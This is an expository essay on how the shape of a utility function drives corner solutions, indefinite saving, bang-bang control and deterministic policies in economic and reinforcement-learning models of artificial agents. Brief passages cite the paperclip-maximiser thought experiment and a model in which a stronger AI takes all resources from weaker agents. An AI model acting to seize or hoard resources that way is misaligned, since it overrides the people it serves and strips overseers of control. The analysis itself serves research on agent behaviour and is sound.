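# How the Shape of a Utility Function Drives Extreme Behaviour in Economic Models of Artificial Agents

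## Agents, goods, budgets and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might bring about, and the agent chooses the outcome with the highest number among those it can reach. Economists developed utility functions to describe shoppers and investors, and researchers who worry about advanced AI have borrowed them to describe machines. In their models, an artificial agent is little more than a utility function and a stock of resources. In many of these models, the agent behaves in alarming ways, such as putting all its resources into a single product, postponing all consumption, or betting everything on one gamble. Some of this behaviour follows from having a goal and the means to pursue it, and some follows from the easily overlooked assumption that utility increases linearly with the amount of the good. Telling these two causes apart requires a few tools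 from introductory microeconomics.

### A budget of compute

Suppose an agent has 100 units of compute, such as processor time, and can use them to produce two goods, mathematical proofs and translated pages. Let x be the number of proofs and y the number of pages. Each unit of compute produces one proof or one page, and fractional amounts, such as 37.5 proofs, are allowed.

The feasible set is every combination of goods that fits within the agent's compute budget, so x + y ≤ 100 with neither amount below zero. On a graph with proofs on the horizontal axis and pages on the vertical, it is a triangle with corners at the origin, 100 proofs and 100 pages. The sloping edge is the budget line, where the agent spends all its compute. Its slope is the rate at which the agent can swap one good for the other, here one page per proof. If each proof took two units of compute, the constraint would become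 2x + y ≤ 100, the line would run from 100 pages to 50 proofs, and the agent would have to give up two pages for each extra proof.

So far none of this depends on what the agent wants. That comes in with the utility function, and two candidates are enough to show the contrast that matters:

- a linear one, U = 3x + 2y
- a logarithmic one, U = log x + log y (natural logarithms throughout)

Marginal utility is the extra utility from a little more of one good while the amount of the other stays the same. Under the linear function, each extra proof adds 3, however many the agent already has. Under the logarithmic one, the marginal utility of proofs is 1/x, so the tenth proof adds about 0.1 and the fiftieth about 0.02. Economists call this decline diminishing marginal utility. The phrase is also used in training language models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a first-person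 description, meant to shape a model's conduct, in which money, compute and other assets have "steeply diminishing marginal utility" for the model.

An indifference curve joins all the bundles that give the agent the same utility. For 3x + 2y these curves are parallel straight lines. For log x + log y they bend toward the origin, steep where proofs are scarce and flat where they are plentiful. The steepness at any point is the marginal rate of substitution, the number of pages the agent would give up for one more proof, and it equals the marginal utility of a proof divided by the marginal utility of a page. The linear agent would give up 1.5 pages for a proof at every point on the graph. For the logarithmic agent the rate is y/x. Holding 20 proofs and 80 pages, it would trade at four pages per proof, and holding 80 proofs and 20 pages, at a quarter of a page. (These are rates for very small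 trades. For one whole extra proof, starting from 20 and 80, it would give up about 3.8 pages.)

The slope of the budget line is the rate at which the agent can trade one good for the other, and the marginal rate of substitution is the rate at which it is willing to. How these rates compare along the budget line determines whether the best bundle contains some of both goods or lies at a corner of the triangle.

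### When only the ranking matters

When an agent knows exactly what each choice will bring, only the order of the utility numbers affects what it does, not their size. The agent picks the option with the highest utility, so applying an increasing transformation to the function, such as taking the logarithm, doubling it or adding a million, doesn't change its choices. Economists call a utility function interpreted this way ordinal.

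The function xy ranks bundles exactly as log x + log y does, because the second is the logarithm of the first. The marginal utility of a proof falls as proofs accumulate under log x + log y, but under xy it stays constant at y. Under certainty, the modeller can therefore add or remove diminishing marginal utility by switching between such functions, without changing any of the agent's choices. The marginal rate of substitution is y/x under either function, because it describes trades the agent would accept.

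The same thing happens with the linear agent. If its utility is log(3x + 2y) instead of 3x + 2y, each extra proof adds less utility than the one before, but the indifference curves are the same straight lines and the agent makes the same choice from any budget. To change behaviour under certainty, a modeller has to change the rate at which the agent would swap one good for the other, for example by curving the utility of each good separately.

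### When the curvature matters

A ranking of outcomes is not enough when an agent must choose between gambles, because the choice can depend on which numbers are used to represent that ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble has even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the best outcome is numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

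The standard repair is expected utility. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up, and choose the gamble with the highest sum:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

This only makes sense if the sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful, and we can measure them with gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a person choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 0.75 if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, or 4 if they have 1 and 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once they are chosen, the person's preferences fix every other utility.

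John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when an agent's preferences fit this mould. There are four conditions:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into two options does not reverse the preference between them.

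An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some function u. Any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences equals a·u + b, where a > 0, so log n can no longer replace n as the utility function.

Suppose proofs are the only good, and one agent has utility n, where n is the number of proofs, while another has utility log n. If both have compute and face no uncertainty, each makes as many proofs as it can, so they behave identically. They behave differently when offered a choice between 10 proofs for sure and a fair coin flip that yields either 1 proof or 25. The first agent takes the coin flip because its average of 13 proofs is more than 10. The second takes the 10 proofs because log 10 is about 2.30, while the average of log 1 and log 25 is about 1.61.

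Economists summarise such attitudes with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. For the coin, it is 13 proofs for the first agent and 5 for the second. An agent with linear utility is risk-neutral because its certainty equivalent always equals the gamble's average payoff (Rao, 2020, *Understanding Risk-Aversion through Utility Theory*). Where the utility function bends downward, the certainty equivalent is below that average.

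Expected utility has two limitations. First, it uses one curve to represent both attitudes to risk and the value of additional money, so the curve doesn't show whether someone who turns down a long shot at a fortune dislikes the risk or has no use for a fortune. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) notes this limitation in its own measurements. Second, people regularly violate the independence condition. In a version of a puzzle that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people choose a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no utility curve over money can produce both choices. Models of artificial agents mostly assume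 expected utility anyway.

### A family of curves with one dial

Comparing linear and curved utility is easier with a family of functions that runs smoothly from one to the other. The usual family has constant relative risk aversion, and a single number γ sets how sharply it bends. For a positive amount x:

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ) if γ is not 1, and u(x) = log x if γ = 1

The "− 1" in the numerator only shifts the zero point, and some textbooks omit it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Attitudes Towards Risk* leaves it out and uses ρ instead of γ. Marginal utility is x^(−γ) in every case. The last column of the table below applies each curve to the coin flip between 1 proof and 25.

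| γ | u(x) | Marginal utility | Certainty equivalent of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x − 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 | log x | 1/x | 5 |
| 2 | 1 − 1/x | 1/x² | about 1.9 |

At γ = 0, the hundredth unit adds as much utility as the first. At γ = 1, equal proportional increases add equal utility, so going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much as going from 50 to 100. At γ = 2, the curve flattens quickly. Utility is 0.9 at 10 units and 0.99 at 100, and it keeps rising with every extra unit but never reaches 1.

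The name comes from a standard measure of curvature, −x·u″(x)/u′(x), which for this family equals γ at every x. As a result, multiplying all the prizes by some factor multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same factor. If both prizes are ten times larger, so that the coin pays 10 or 250, the three certainty equivalents rise to 130, 50 and about 19. The family also works for two goods under certainty if the modeller applies the curve to each good and adds the results (log x + log y is the case γ = 1). In that setting, γ governs how readily the agent swaps one good for the other.

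### Four ways for an optimum to go wrong

Textbook problems tend to have a single best bundle that contains some of everything and shifts a little when prices shift a little. Models of artificial agents often lack one. Call an optimum degenerate if it has any of these four forms:

1. It is extreme. The agent spends all 100 units on proofs and none on pages, which economists call a corner solution.
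2. It jumps. The price of a proof moves by one per cent and the whole budget moves from proofs to pages.
3. It is tied. Every split of the 100 units scores the same, so the model makes no prediction about which one the agent picks.
4. It does not exist. Tell an agent to make as many proofs as possible and put no limit on its compute, and every plan loses to a plan with one proof more.

The label is a mathematical description, not a judgement of the behaviour. Spending nothing on translated pages is sensible if nobody has any use for them. These forms also depend on the feasible set, not just the utility function. In the compute example, a best bundle always exists because both goods have positive prices, the budget is finite, and both utility functions are continuous. An optimum can fail to exist only if the modeller removes a limit of this kind.

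### Why modellers reach for the straight line

Linear utility is easy to maximise. The modeller can find the best bundle by comparing a few ratios, without calculus, and under risk needs only the average of each gamble, not its spread. Linear utility also seems to fit one of the simplest goals, "maximise the number of X". The best-known example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment, in which a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. Some real systems also behave as if their utility were roughly linear. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer language models were closer to risk-neutral than older ones and often treated the amount of a good as its utility, though Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were exceptions and behaved more cautiously.

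The instruction to make "as many paperclips as possible" fits many utility functions. If n is the number of paperclips, then n, log n and 1 − 1/n all fit, since each rises with every paperclip. The instruction only ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain. "Maximise the expected number of paperclips" also assumes that utility is linear in n, which makes a difference once the agent faces a gamble.

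Models that make utility linear in goods often also assume that resources convert linearly into goods. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems cautious about resources, states both assumptions. It imagines an AI that is risk-neutral in paperclips and then supposes, "to make things simple", that resources convert linearly into paperclips, which makes the AI risk-neutral in resources too. The result changes if the conversion is not linear. Suppose an agent is risk-neutral in proofs, but the easy proofs run out, so that c units of compute yield only √c proofs. The agent will prefer 40 units of compute for sure, which yield about 6.3 proofs, to an even chance of 100 units or nothing, which yields 5 proofs on average. Forethought uses the same choice, with dollars in place of compute, to illustrate risk aversion, but this agent makes it even though its utility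 is linear in proofs.

Some models of the paperclip story do not require a linear utility function. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models an economy in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones hold, then adds an AI stronger than any human. The AI ends up with all the resources if it meets only one further condition, which is that its utility is still rising, however slowly, when it holds them all.

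## Why linear utility puts everything into one good

The agent with utility 3x + 2y would give up to 1.5 pages for another proof, however many of each it already has, and its budget line lets it trade one page for one proof. So it gains from every swap of pages for proofs until it has no pages left. A little algebra extends this to any weights and prices.

### Utility per unit of compute

Let utility be a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with both weights positive. Each unit of the first good takes p₁ units of compute, and each unit of the second takes p₂. The agent has m units of compute and uses them all, so p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ = m.

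1. One unit of compute buys 1/p₁ of good 1, which adds a₁/p₁ to utility. Spent on good 2, it adds a₂/p₂.
2. Moving one unit of compute from good 2 to good 1 therefore changes utility by a₁/p₁ − a₂/p₂.
3. Neither x₁ nor x₂ appears in that difference, so the last unit moved brings the same gain or loss as the first.
4. If the difference is positive, the agent moves everything and ends with m/p₁ of good 1 and none of good 2. If it is negative, the agent ends with m/p₂ of good 2. If it is zero, every split gives the same utility.

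In the running example the ratios are 3 and 2, so the agent makes 100 proofs and gets a utility of 300. If a proof takes two units of compute instead of one, the ratios are 1.5 and 2, and the agent makes 100 pages for a utility of 200. The agent switches from proofs to pages once a proof takes more than 1.5 units. Oregon State University's *Consumer Choice*, a textbook chapter, gives the everyday example of someone who likes Coke and Pepsi equally and so has no reason to buy any Pepsi at $1.50 when Coke costs $1.

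Only step 3 depends on linearity. When marginal utility falls as the agent buys more, the two ratios move towards each other, and the agent can often stop where they are equal, with some of both goods. Oregon State University calls this the "equal bang for the buck" condition. The linear agent's purchases don't change its ratios, so it can't make them equal. At its optimum, it would still trade pages for proofs at the going rate if it had any pages.

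With a thousand goods, the whole budget still goes to the good with the highest ratio of weight to price. "Good" has a broad meaning here. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) allows it to cover the amounts of attention someone devotes to two projects, and consumption this year and consumption next year can also be two goods.

### Vertices

The two-good result is a case of the general theorem that a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a vertex. A polytope is a bounded shape with flat sides, in any number of dimensions, and a vertex is a point that doesn't lie between two other points of the shape.

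Gleich (2025) sketches a short proof in *The Geometry of Simplex Method for Linear Programs*. Any point of a polytope is a weighted average of its vertices. Because the function is linear, its value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For example, the bundle of 40 proofs and 40 pages, which leaves 20 units of compute idle, is a weighted average of the all-proofs vertex (40%), the all-pages vertex (40%) and the origin (20%). Its utility is 0.4 × 300 + 0.4 × 200 + 0.2 × 0 = 200, compared with 300 at the all-proofs vertex.

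The theorem in Brown University's *Extreme Points of Feasible Regions + Simplex Algorithm (I)* (2022) requires the feasible region to be bounded, since otherwise there may be no best point. Points other than vertices can also be optimal, because when two vertices tie for best, every point between them is equally good.

A vertex need not contain only one good, however. Suppose the agent also has 150 gigabytes of memory, of which each proof uses two and each page one. The feasible set now has four vertices:

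| Proofs | Pages | Utility (3x + 2y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 0 | 225 |
| 50 | 50 | 250 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 |

The agent does best with an even split between proofs and pages, although its utility is still linear. Proofs would be the better choice if only compute were limited, and pages if only memory were, but with both limited the agent gains most by using up both. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London prove the general rule that a vertex never contains more goods than there are constraints. An agent with one budget can therefore reach its maximum with a single good, and an agent with two scarce resources and a thousand possible products needs at most two of them.

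Agricultural economists saw the effects of this rule when they compared linear models with real farms. *Positive Mathematical Programming* (Howitt, 1991) calls the problem "overspecialization", because farmers grow more crops than the models have binding constraints. Modellers usually responded by limiting the acreage of each crop until the output matched what farmers did. Howitt objects that such a model largely returns the limits the modeller put in, which may be wrong once policy changes. The same objection applies to a model of an artificial agent that diversifies only because the modeller capped each activity.

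### What a one per cent error does

Return to a single budget of 100 units, with both goods at one unit each, and make the weights nearly equal.

| Weight on proofs | Weight on pages | Optimal proofs : pages | Best utility | Utility of a 50:50 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 100 : 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0 : 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | any split | 100 | 100 |

A change of one hundredth in each weight moves the entire budget, yet an agent that picked the wrong corner would lose only one per cent of its utility. This is an instance of a general result, Berge's maximum theorem. The theorem requires utility to be continuous and the feasible set to be closed, bounded and continuously varying (Delatte, 2022), and these conditions hold here. The best attainable utility therefore changes without jumps. The choice can jump, but only at a point where the old and new choices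 tie.

If one weight in the model is wrong by one per cent, the estimate of how much utility the agent can get will be wrong by about one per cent at most, but the model may predict 100 proofs when the agent will actually produce 100 pages. An error in the price of a proof has the same effect, since only the ratios of weight to price matter. Energy system modellers have this problem too, because a trivial difference in cost can decide which power plant or other technology a model builds. *Cost Uncertainties in Energy System Optimisation Models* (2019) calls this "penny switching" and proposes replacing the linear model with a quadratic one to avoid it.

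This fragility arises only when the goods are nearly tied. With weights of 3 and 2, the weight on proofs could fall by almost a third before the agent switched to pages. If the linear form is right, a modeller who is confident that one good beats another by a wide margin can be fairly confident which corner the agent will choose.

In *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990), George Dantzig, who invented the standard method for solving such problems, recalls having a computer choose his meals in the early 1950s, when he was trying to lose weight. The objective was to feel full, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water, on under 1,500 calories a day. The first menu was plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar, which was included because his data source listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. He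 capped the cubes at three and got two pounds of bran. When he capped the bran, the menu stayed almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Bran and molasses were apparently close in nutritional content, so limiting one led the program to choose the other. When one good is capped, a linear objective tends to shift resources to the next-best good, because nothing makes the agent spread them across several.

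When there is an exact tie, the model makes no prediction, but software still returns an answer. Dantzig's simplex method, as Gleich explains, moves from vertex to vertex, so it will report one of the two extremes. A reader could mistake an output of "100 proofs, 0 pages" for a finding about the agent, when it comes from the way the software searches.

### Preferences and opportunities both have to be flat

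So far, every proof has taken the same amount of compute. Without that assumption, linear utility no longer implies a corner. Suppose, as in the earlier case where the easy proofs run out, that c units of compute yield √c proofs, and that pages work the same way. Then x proofs take x² units and y pages take y², so the feasible set is x² + y² ≤ 100, a quarter of a disc.

If both goods have a weight of 1, an agent that makes only proofs gets 10 of them, for a utility of 10. If it divides its compute evenly, it gets about 7.07 of each good, for a utility of about 14.14, which is the best it can do. Starting from all proofs, giving up the tenth frees 19 units of compute, enough for more than four pages. The agent is still willing to trade proofs for pages one for one, but it now does better with a mixture because each additional unit of a good takes more compute than the last.

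The jump also disappears. With weights of 1.00 and 0.99, the agent makes about 7.11 proofs and 7.04 pages, and swapping the weights swaps the amounts.

Howitt uses this kind of curvature to correct the farm models. In his example, farmers plant three acres of wheat and two of oats, although wheat earns more per acre on average. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose oats clear $100 on every acre, while wheat starts at $160 an acre and loses $20 with each acre planted, because the farmer has to use less and less suitable soil. Beyond three acres, more wheat would earn less than oats, so the farmer stops there and makes $590 in all. A linear model built from the average returns on those acres would use $130 an acre for wheat and $100 for oats. It would put all five acres into wheat and predict $650, but the farmer would make only $550 by planting that way.

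The corner result therefore needs two constant rates: the rate at which the agent is willing to trade one good for another, and the rate at which it can. The agent then puts everything into one good unless the two rates are equal, in which case every split gives the same utility. In the memory example, a single kink in the boundary meant that the second rate wasn't constant. Curvature in the utility function or the boundary makes a mixture possible but doesn't guarantee one, since a slight curve may not outweigh a large difference in value between the goods.

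Convex utility can also produce corners by itself. Osborne and Rubinstein consider a buyer who spends everything on the cheaper of two goods, and point out that x + y is one of several utility functions that fit this behaviour. Others are the larger of x and y, and x² + y², here a utility function instead of a constraint. Under x² + y², each extra unit of a good is worth more than the one before, as it might be for an agent that prefers deep expertise in one skill to a little ability in many. An agent putting everything into one good is therefore weak evidence that its utility is linear.

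When prices are equal, the two functions rank the possible splits differently. Under x + y, every split is equally good, while under x² + y² a 50:50 split gives a utility of 5,000 and putting everything into one good gives 10,000. One way to tell the two agents apart is to measure how much each would pay to avoid being made to diversify. When prices are nearly equal, the linear agent would pay almost nothing.

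### What the straight line is good for

Economists know this and still use linear utility, often for only one of the goods. Quasilinear utility has the form v(x) + y, where v has diminishing returns and utility is linear in y. Usually y is money to spend on everything else, which lets economists measure the benefit of x in money.

Zheng (2020), in *Consumer's Decision*, works through a case with utility 2√x + y, where x costs $2 a unit and y costs $6. A dollar spent on y always adds 1/6 to utility. A dollar spent on x adds 1/(2√x), which falls as the buyer gets more x and reaches 1/6 at nine units, or $18 worth. So a buyer with $18 or less spends all of it on x, a corner solution even though x has diminishing returns. A richer buyer takes nine units of x and spends the rest on y.

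Because demand for x stops depending on income, the effect of a price change is easy to isolate, which makes the form popular in studies of auctions and of taxes on a single product. It is safe there as long as x takes a small part of the budget, but much less safe for an agent whose resources grow a great deal. With $1,800 in Zheng's example, the buyer spends one per cent on x and 99 per cent on y. An artificial agent with many modest goals and one linear goal would behave the same way, and as it grew richer, its budget would look more and more like that of an agent with only the linear goal.

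A fully linear utility function is right when the goods are interchangeable. Osborne and Rubinstein say that x + y makes sense when two goods differ only in ways that don't matter to the consumer. If an agent can run the same job in either of two data centres with the same result, it is sensible to predict that the agent will send the whole job to the cheaper one.

For small changes, a linear function is a fair approximation to almost any smooth preference. Consider the agent from the previous section with utility log x + log y, holding 20 proofs and 80 pages, where it values a proof at four pages. Under a linear approximation with weights 4 and 1, giving up three pages for one more proof is a good trade, and the agent's actual utility also rises, since xy goes from 1,600 to 1,617. Giving up 60 pages for 20 more proofs is twenty times as good under the approximation, but it leaves the agent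 with 40 proofs and 20 pages, and xy falls to 800. Howitt describes the same limit in farm policy: averages can stand in for marginal values only over a range small enough for the linear form to hold throughout. Moving an entire budget into one good is about the largest change an agent can make, so a linear approximation is not a sound basis for forecasting it.

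## Linear objectives over time

Proofs made this year and proofs made next year can count as two goods, so an agent that can save faces the same kind of choice as one that divides its compute between proofs and pages. The return on savings determines how much the agent must set aside now for each later proof. An agent with linear utility again picks the good that adds the most utility per unit of today's resources, but the list of goods may now be endless, because there is always a later date.

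### Saving

Suppose the agent holds 100 credits, and each credit pays for one proof whenever the agent spends it. Unspent credits grow at a continuous rate r, and the agent discounts future utility at a continuous rate ρ. The discount rate can represent impatience or risk. If an agent has no impatience but faces a constant 3% annual risk of a shutdown that would end its work, it plans as if ρ were 3%.

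A credit saved for t years buys e^(rt) proofs, and each of them counts e^(−ρt) times as much as a proof today. The saved credit is therefore worth e^((r−ρ)t) times as much as one spent now, which leaves three cases:

- If r is higher than ρ, every delay pays. With r = 5% and ρ = 3%, a credit deferred for 100 years is worth about 7.4 times as much, and one deferred for 200 years about 55 times. No best date exists, and an agent that kept postponing would never make a proof.
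- If r is lower than ρ, the agent spends everything at once.
- If the two are equal, all dates are equally good.

With a deadline, an optimal plan exists again, but it still changes abruptly when the rate of return r crosses the discount rate ρ. If the agent must spend its credits within 100 years and ρ is 3%, it waits until the deadline when r is 3.01% and spends everything immediately when r is 2.99%. In either case, doing the opposite would reduce its utility by about 1%.

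Now let the agent have diminishing returns at each moment. If it spends at a rate of c credits a year, its marginal utility is c^(−γ), as in the constant relative risk aversion family. The best plan follows from comparing dates:

1. Moving a little spending from today to date t multiplies it by e^(rt), and the agent discounts the result by e^(−ρt). Each credit moved therefore adds e^((r−ρ)t) × c(t)^(−γ) to utility.
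2. At an optimum this amount is the same for every date, since otherwise the agent would gain by moving spending to a better one.
3. Marginal utility must therefore fall at the rate r − ρ, which happens if spending grows at the rate g = (r − ρ)/γ.

Frank Ramsey derived this result in 1928, and economists call it the Keynes–Ramsey rule. The agent must also be able to afford the plan. Spending that starts at c₀ and grows at rate g forever costs c₀/(r − g) in today's credits if g is less than r. If g is r or more, the cost is infinite for any positive c₀. Since the rule sets g = (r − ρ)/γ, the plan is affordable only if γ > 1 − ρ/r, which is 0.4 at these rates.

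| γ | Growth of spending per year | Initial spending per year, as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 5% | no optimum |
| 0.25 | 8% | no optimum |

Mild curvature is therefore not enough to prevent extreme behaviour. At γ = 0.25 the agent has diminishing marginal utility, but under the rule it must increase spending by 8% a year out of savings that grow by 5%. Total utility has no upper limit, and the agent can always do better by spending less at first.

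A deadline removes the infinity, but the agents still behave differently. With γ = 0.25 and 100 years to spend its credits, the agent starts by spending about 0.16% of its wealth a year. With 200 years, it starts at less than 0.01%. The agent with γ = 1 starts at about 3% under either deadline. Below the threshold, a modeller therefore needs to know the deadline to predict what the agent does today.

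The threshold for γ rises with the agent's patience. It is 0.8 when ρ = 1% and approaches 1 as ρ approaches zero, so a very patient agent needs utility almost as curved as the logarithm. If ρ is at least as high as r, any positive γ is enough.

So far the return has stayed at 5% however much the agent saved, but growth models usually assume that returns fall as capital accumulates. Even linear utility can then give an optimum. Suppose K machines produce 0.6√K credits a year, the agent can turn credits into machines and back one for one, and ρ is 3%. An extra machine adds 0.3/√K credits a year, which is 6% of its cost when the agent has 25 machines and 3% when it has 100. An agent with linear utility that starts with 25 machines invests its entire output for almost 17 years. When it reaches 100, it stops investing and spends all 6 credits a year. An agent that starts with 150 machines immediately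 converts 50 into credits and spends them.

The agent eventually starts spending because its opportunities have diminishing returns, as the wheat farmer's did. Its path to 100 machines is still extreme, since it spends nothing for almost 17 years. Spending the output of its first 25 machines forever would give it a discounted utility of 100, and waiting raises this to about 121.

### Controls at their limits

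The growth agent saves everything or spends as fast as it can until it reaches the right number of machines. Control theory, which studies how to steer a system over time, calls such behaviour bang-bang control. A control is a setting that the agent can vary, such as a throttle, and under bang-bang control it is always at its upper or lower limit.

If a cart has to travel one metre and stop there as soon as possible, with acceleration between −1 and 1 metre per second squared, the fastest way is to accelerate fully for one second and then brake fully for one second. Using half the available force in each direction would take about 2.8 seconds.

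Lev Pontryagin's maximum principle, from 1956, explains why. At every moment, the optimal control a maximises the immediate reward plus the value of the change it causes in the system. When the control enters linearly, this sum is h × a plus terms that do not contain a, where h is the value of each extra unit of control at that moment. The agent sets a to its upper limit if h is positive and to its lower limit if h is negative, so it switches when h changes sign. This is the earlier choice between two corners, repeated at each moment. If h stays at zero for some time, this condition alone doesn't determine the control. Control theorists call such a stretch a singular arc, and the growth agent is on one while it holds its stock at 100 machines.

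The result changes when the objective penalises the control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski et al., 2021) compares three cases for a control between −1 and 1. The table shows each case for four values of h.

| Cost of the control | h = 0.4 | h = 0.8 | h = 1.2 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| \|a\|, like fuel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a², like energy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

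The fuel-type cost consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so it only adds "off" to the possible settings. The energy-type cost is curved, so it allows intermediate settings, although a large enough h still pushes the control to its limit.

Engineers can use the bang-bang result to save computation. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains a controller against an adversarial disturbance. The control and the disturbance both enter the system linearly, so the method needs only two value estimates per dimension of each to estimate the best action for both sides.

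### Do trained agents go to the limits?

Seyde and colleagues studied why agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to collect reward, so often choose extreme actions. Such agents usually draw their actions from a bell curve over the whole range. The researchers replaced it with a distribution that allows only the minimum or maximum of each action dimension. They tested this with four learning algorithms on simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of benchmarks.

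The restricted agents generally did about as well as the ordinary ones. Ordinary agents also moved toward extreme actions without the restriction, particularly on tasks with a robotic finger, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, they used extreme actions for the swing and actions near zero to keep the pole balanced. This fits the theory, since the reward in that task penalises large actions. Six of the eight tasks had no such penalty.

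A two-setting agent may score well because extreme actions are optimal or because they help it explore. To separate the two explanations, the researchers had new agents imitate trained ones, so they did not have to find a solution themselves. The two-setting students did well on every task except walking with a humanoid body, the other task with an action penalty. Exploration also had an effect. When rewards were rare and actions were penalised, ordinary agents learned to save effort and never solved the task, while the two-setting agents, which could not save effort, solved it.

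In later work, *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)*, Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker (2026) start with the two limits and the midpoint of each action dimension and let the agent add finer settings, up to nine in total. Their method had the highest average score on four of eight tasks, but it scored 3.4% lower than a two-setting agent of the 2021 type at running with the two-legged walker. They don't attribute the method's overall lead to the finer settings, because it differed from its rivals in other ways, such as making more training updates. Starting with all nine settings made some runs collapse, which again suggests that coarse actions help with learning as well as control.

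How often an agent acts at its limits is a poor measure of how well it has solved a bang-bang problem. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) trained agents on a version of the cart task, with ten runs for each variant. The best controller needed about 30.3 steps on average. A standard agent needed 31.6, although it used at least 90% of full force in only 32% of its steps. A variant pushed further towards the limits did so in 99% of its steps but reached the target in only 2% of tests, because it failed to switch direction at the right time. The study is small, but the comparison is clear because the task has a known optimum.

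The training method also affects how often agents use extreme actions. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to walk with a simulated body driven by 80 muscles. In a common set-up, 89% of muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. The researchers then compared three variants that drew commands from an unbounded bell curve and squeezed them smoothly into the permitted range. The variants differed in their use of an entropy bonus, which developers add to keep an agent exploring by rewarding it for spreading its choices widely. The share of commands near a limit was 71% when the bonus was based on the spread before the squeeze, 30% without a bonus, and 19% when it was based on the spread afterwards. The task and its reward were the same throughout, so extreme commands alone can't show that the reward calls for them.

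### Long-run frequencies

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The standard goal is the highest expected return, which is the expected sum of rewards with later ones discounted. To see why this goal is linear, count how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving earlier steps more weight. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, define this occupancy measure as

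λ(s, a) = (1 − β) × Σₜ βᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

where β is the discount factor, a number just below 1, and the sum runs over all steps from zero. The expected return is the sum of r(s, a) × λ(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − β. The frequencies act as quantities of goods, and the rewards are their fixed weights.

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) gives the conditions these frequencies must meet. In each state, the frequency with which the agent acts must equal the frequency with which it starts or arrives there, after discounting. These conditions are linear, so with finitely many states and actions the feasible frequencies form a polytope, and some vertex maximises the linear objective.

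A vertex contains no more goods than constraints. Here the goods are state-action pairs and there is one constraint per state, so a vertex has at most as many pairs with positive frequency as there are states. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one such pair and therefore has exactly one, so some deterministic policy is optimal. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to find an optimal policy by first finding the best frequencies. Dividing each pair's frequency by that of its state then gives the action probabilities. A weighted sum of several rewards is still a linear objective, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it too.

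An additional limit, such as a cap on average energy use, can make randomising worthwhile. It allows one more state-action pair to have a positive value, so the agent may need to mix two actions in one state. Randomising can also help against opponents because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, they may exploit a predictable agent.

### Objectives that reward a mixture

Suppose the agent has a single state and at each step makes either a proof or a page. Let x be the share of steps it spends on proofs and y the share it spends on pages. If a proof earns a reward of 3 and a page earns 2, the objective is 3x + 2y, and the agent makes only proofs. If the objective is log x + log y, the agent divides its steps evenly. It can do so by flipping a coin at each step or, if it remembers its last action, by alternating.

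*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies concave objectives, which have no increasing returns to moving in any direction. Standard reinforcement learning is the linear special case. Other concave objectives include matching the frequencies of an expert and spreading visits as evenly as possible over states and actions. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fixed reward that depends only on the current state and action can't capture this wider class of goals.

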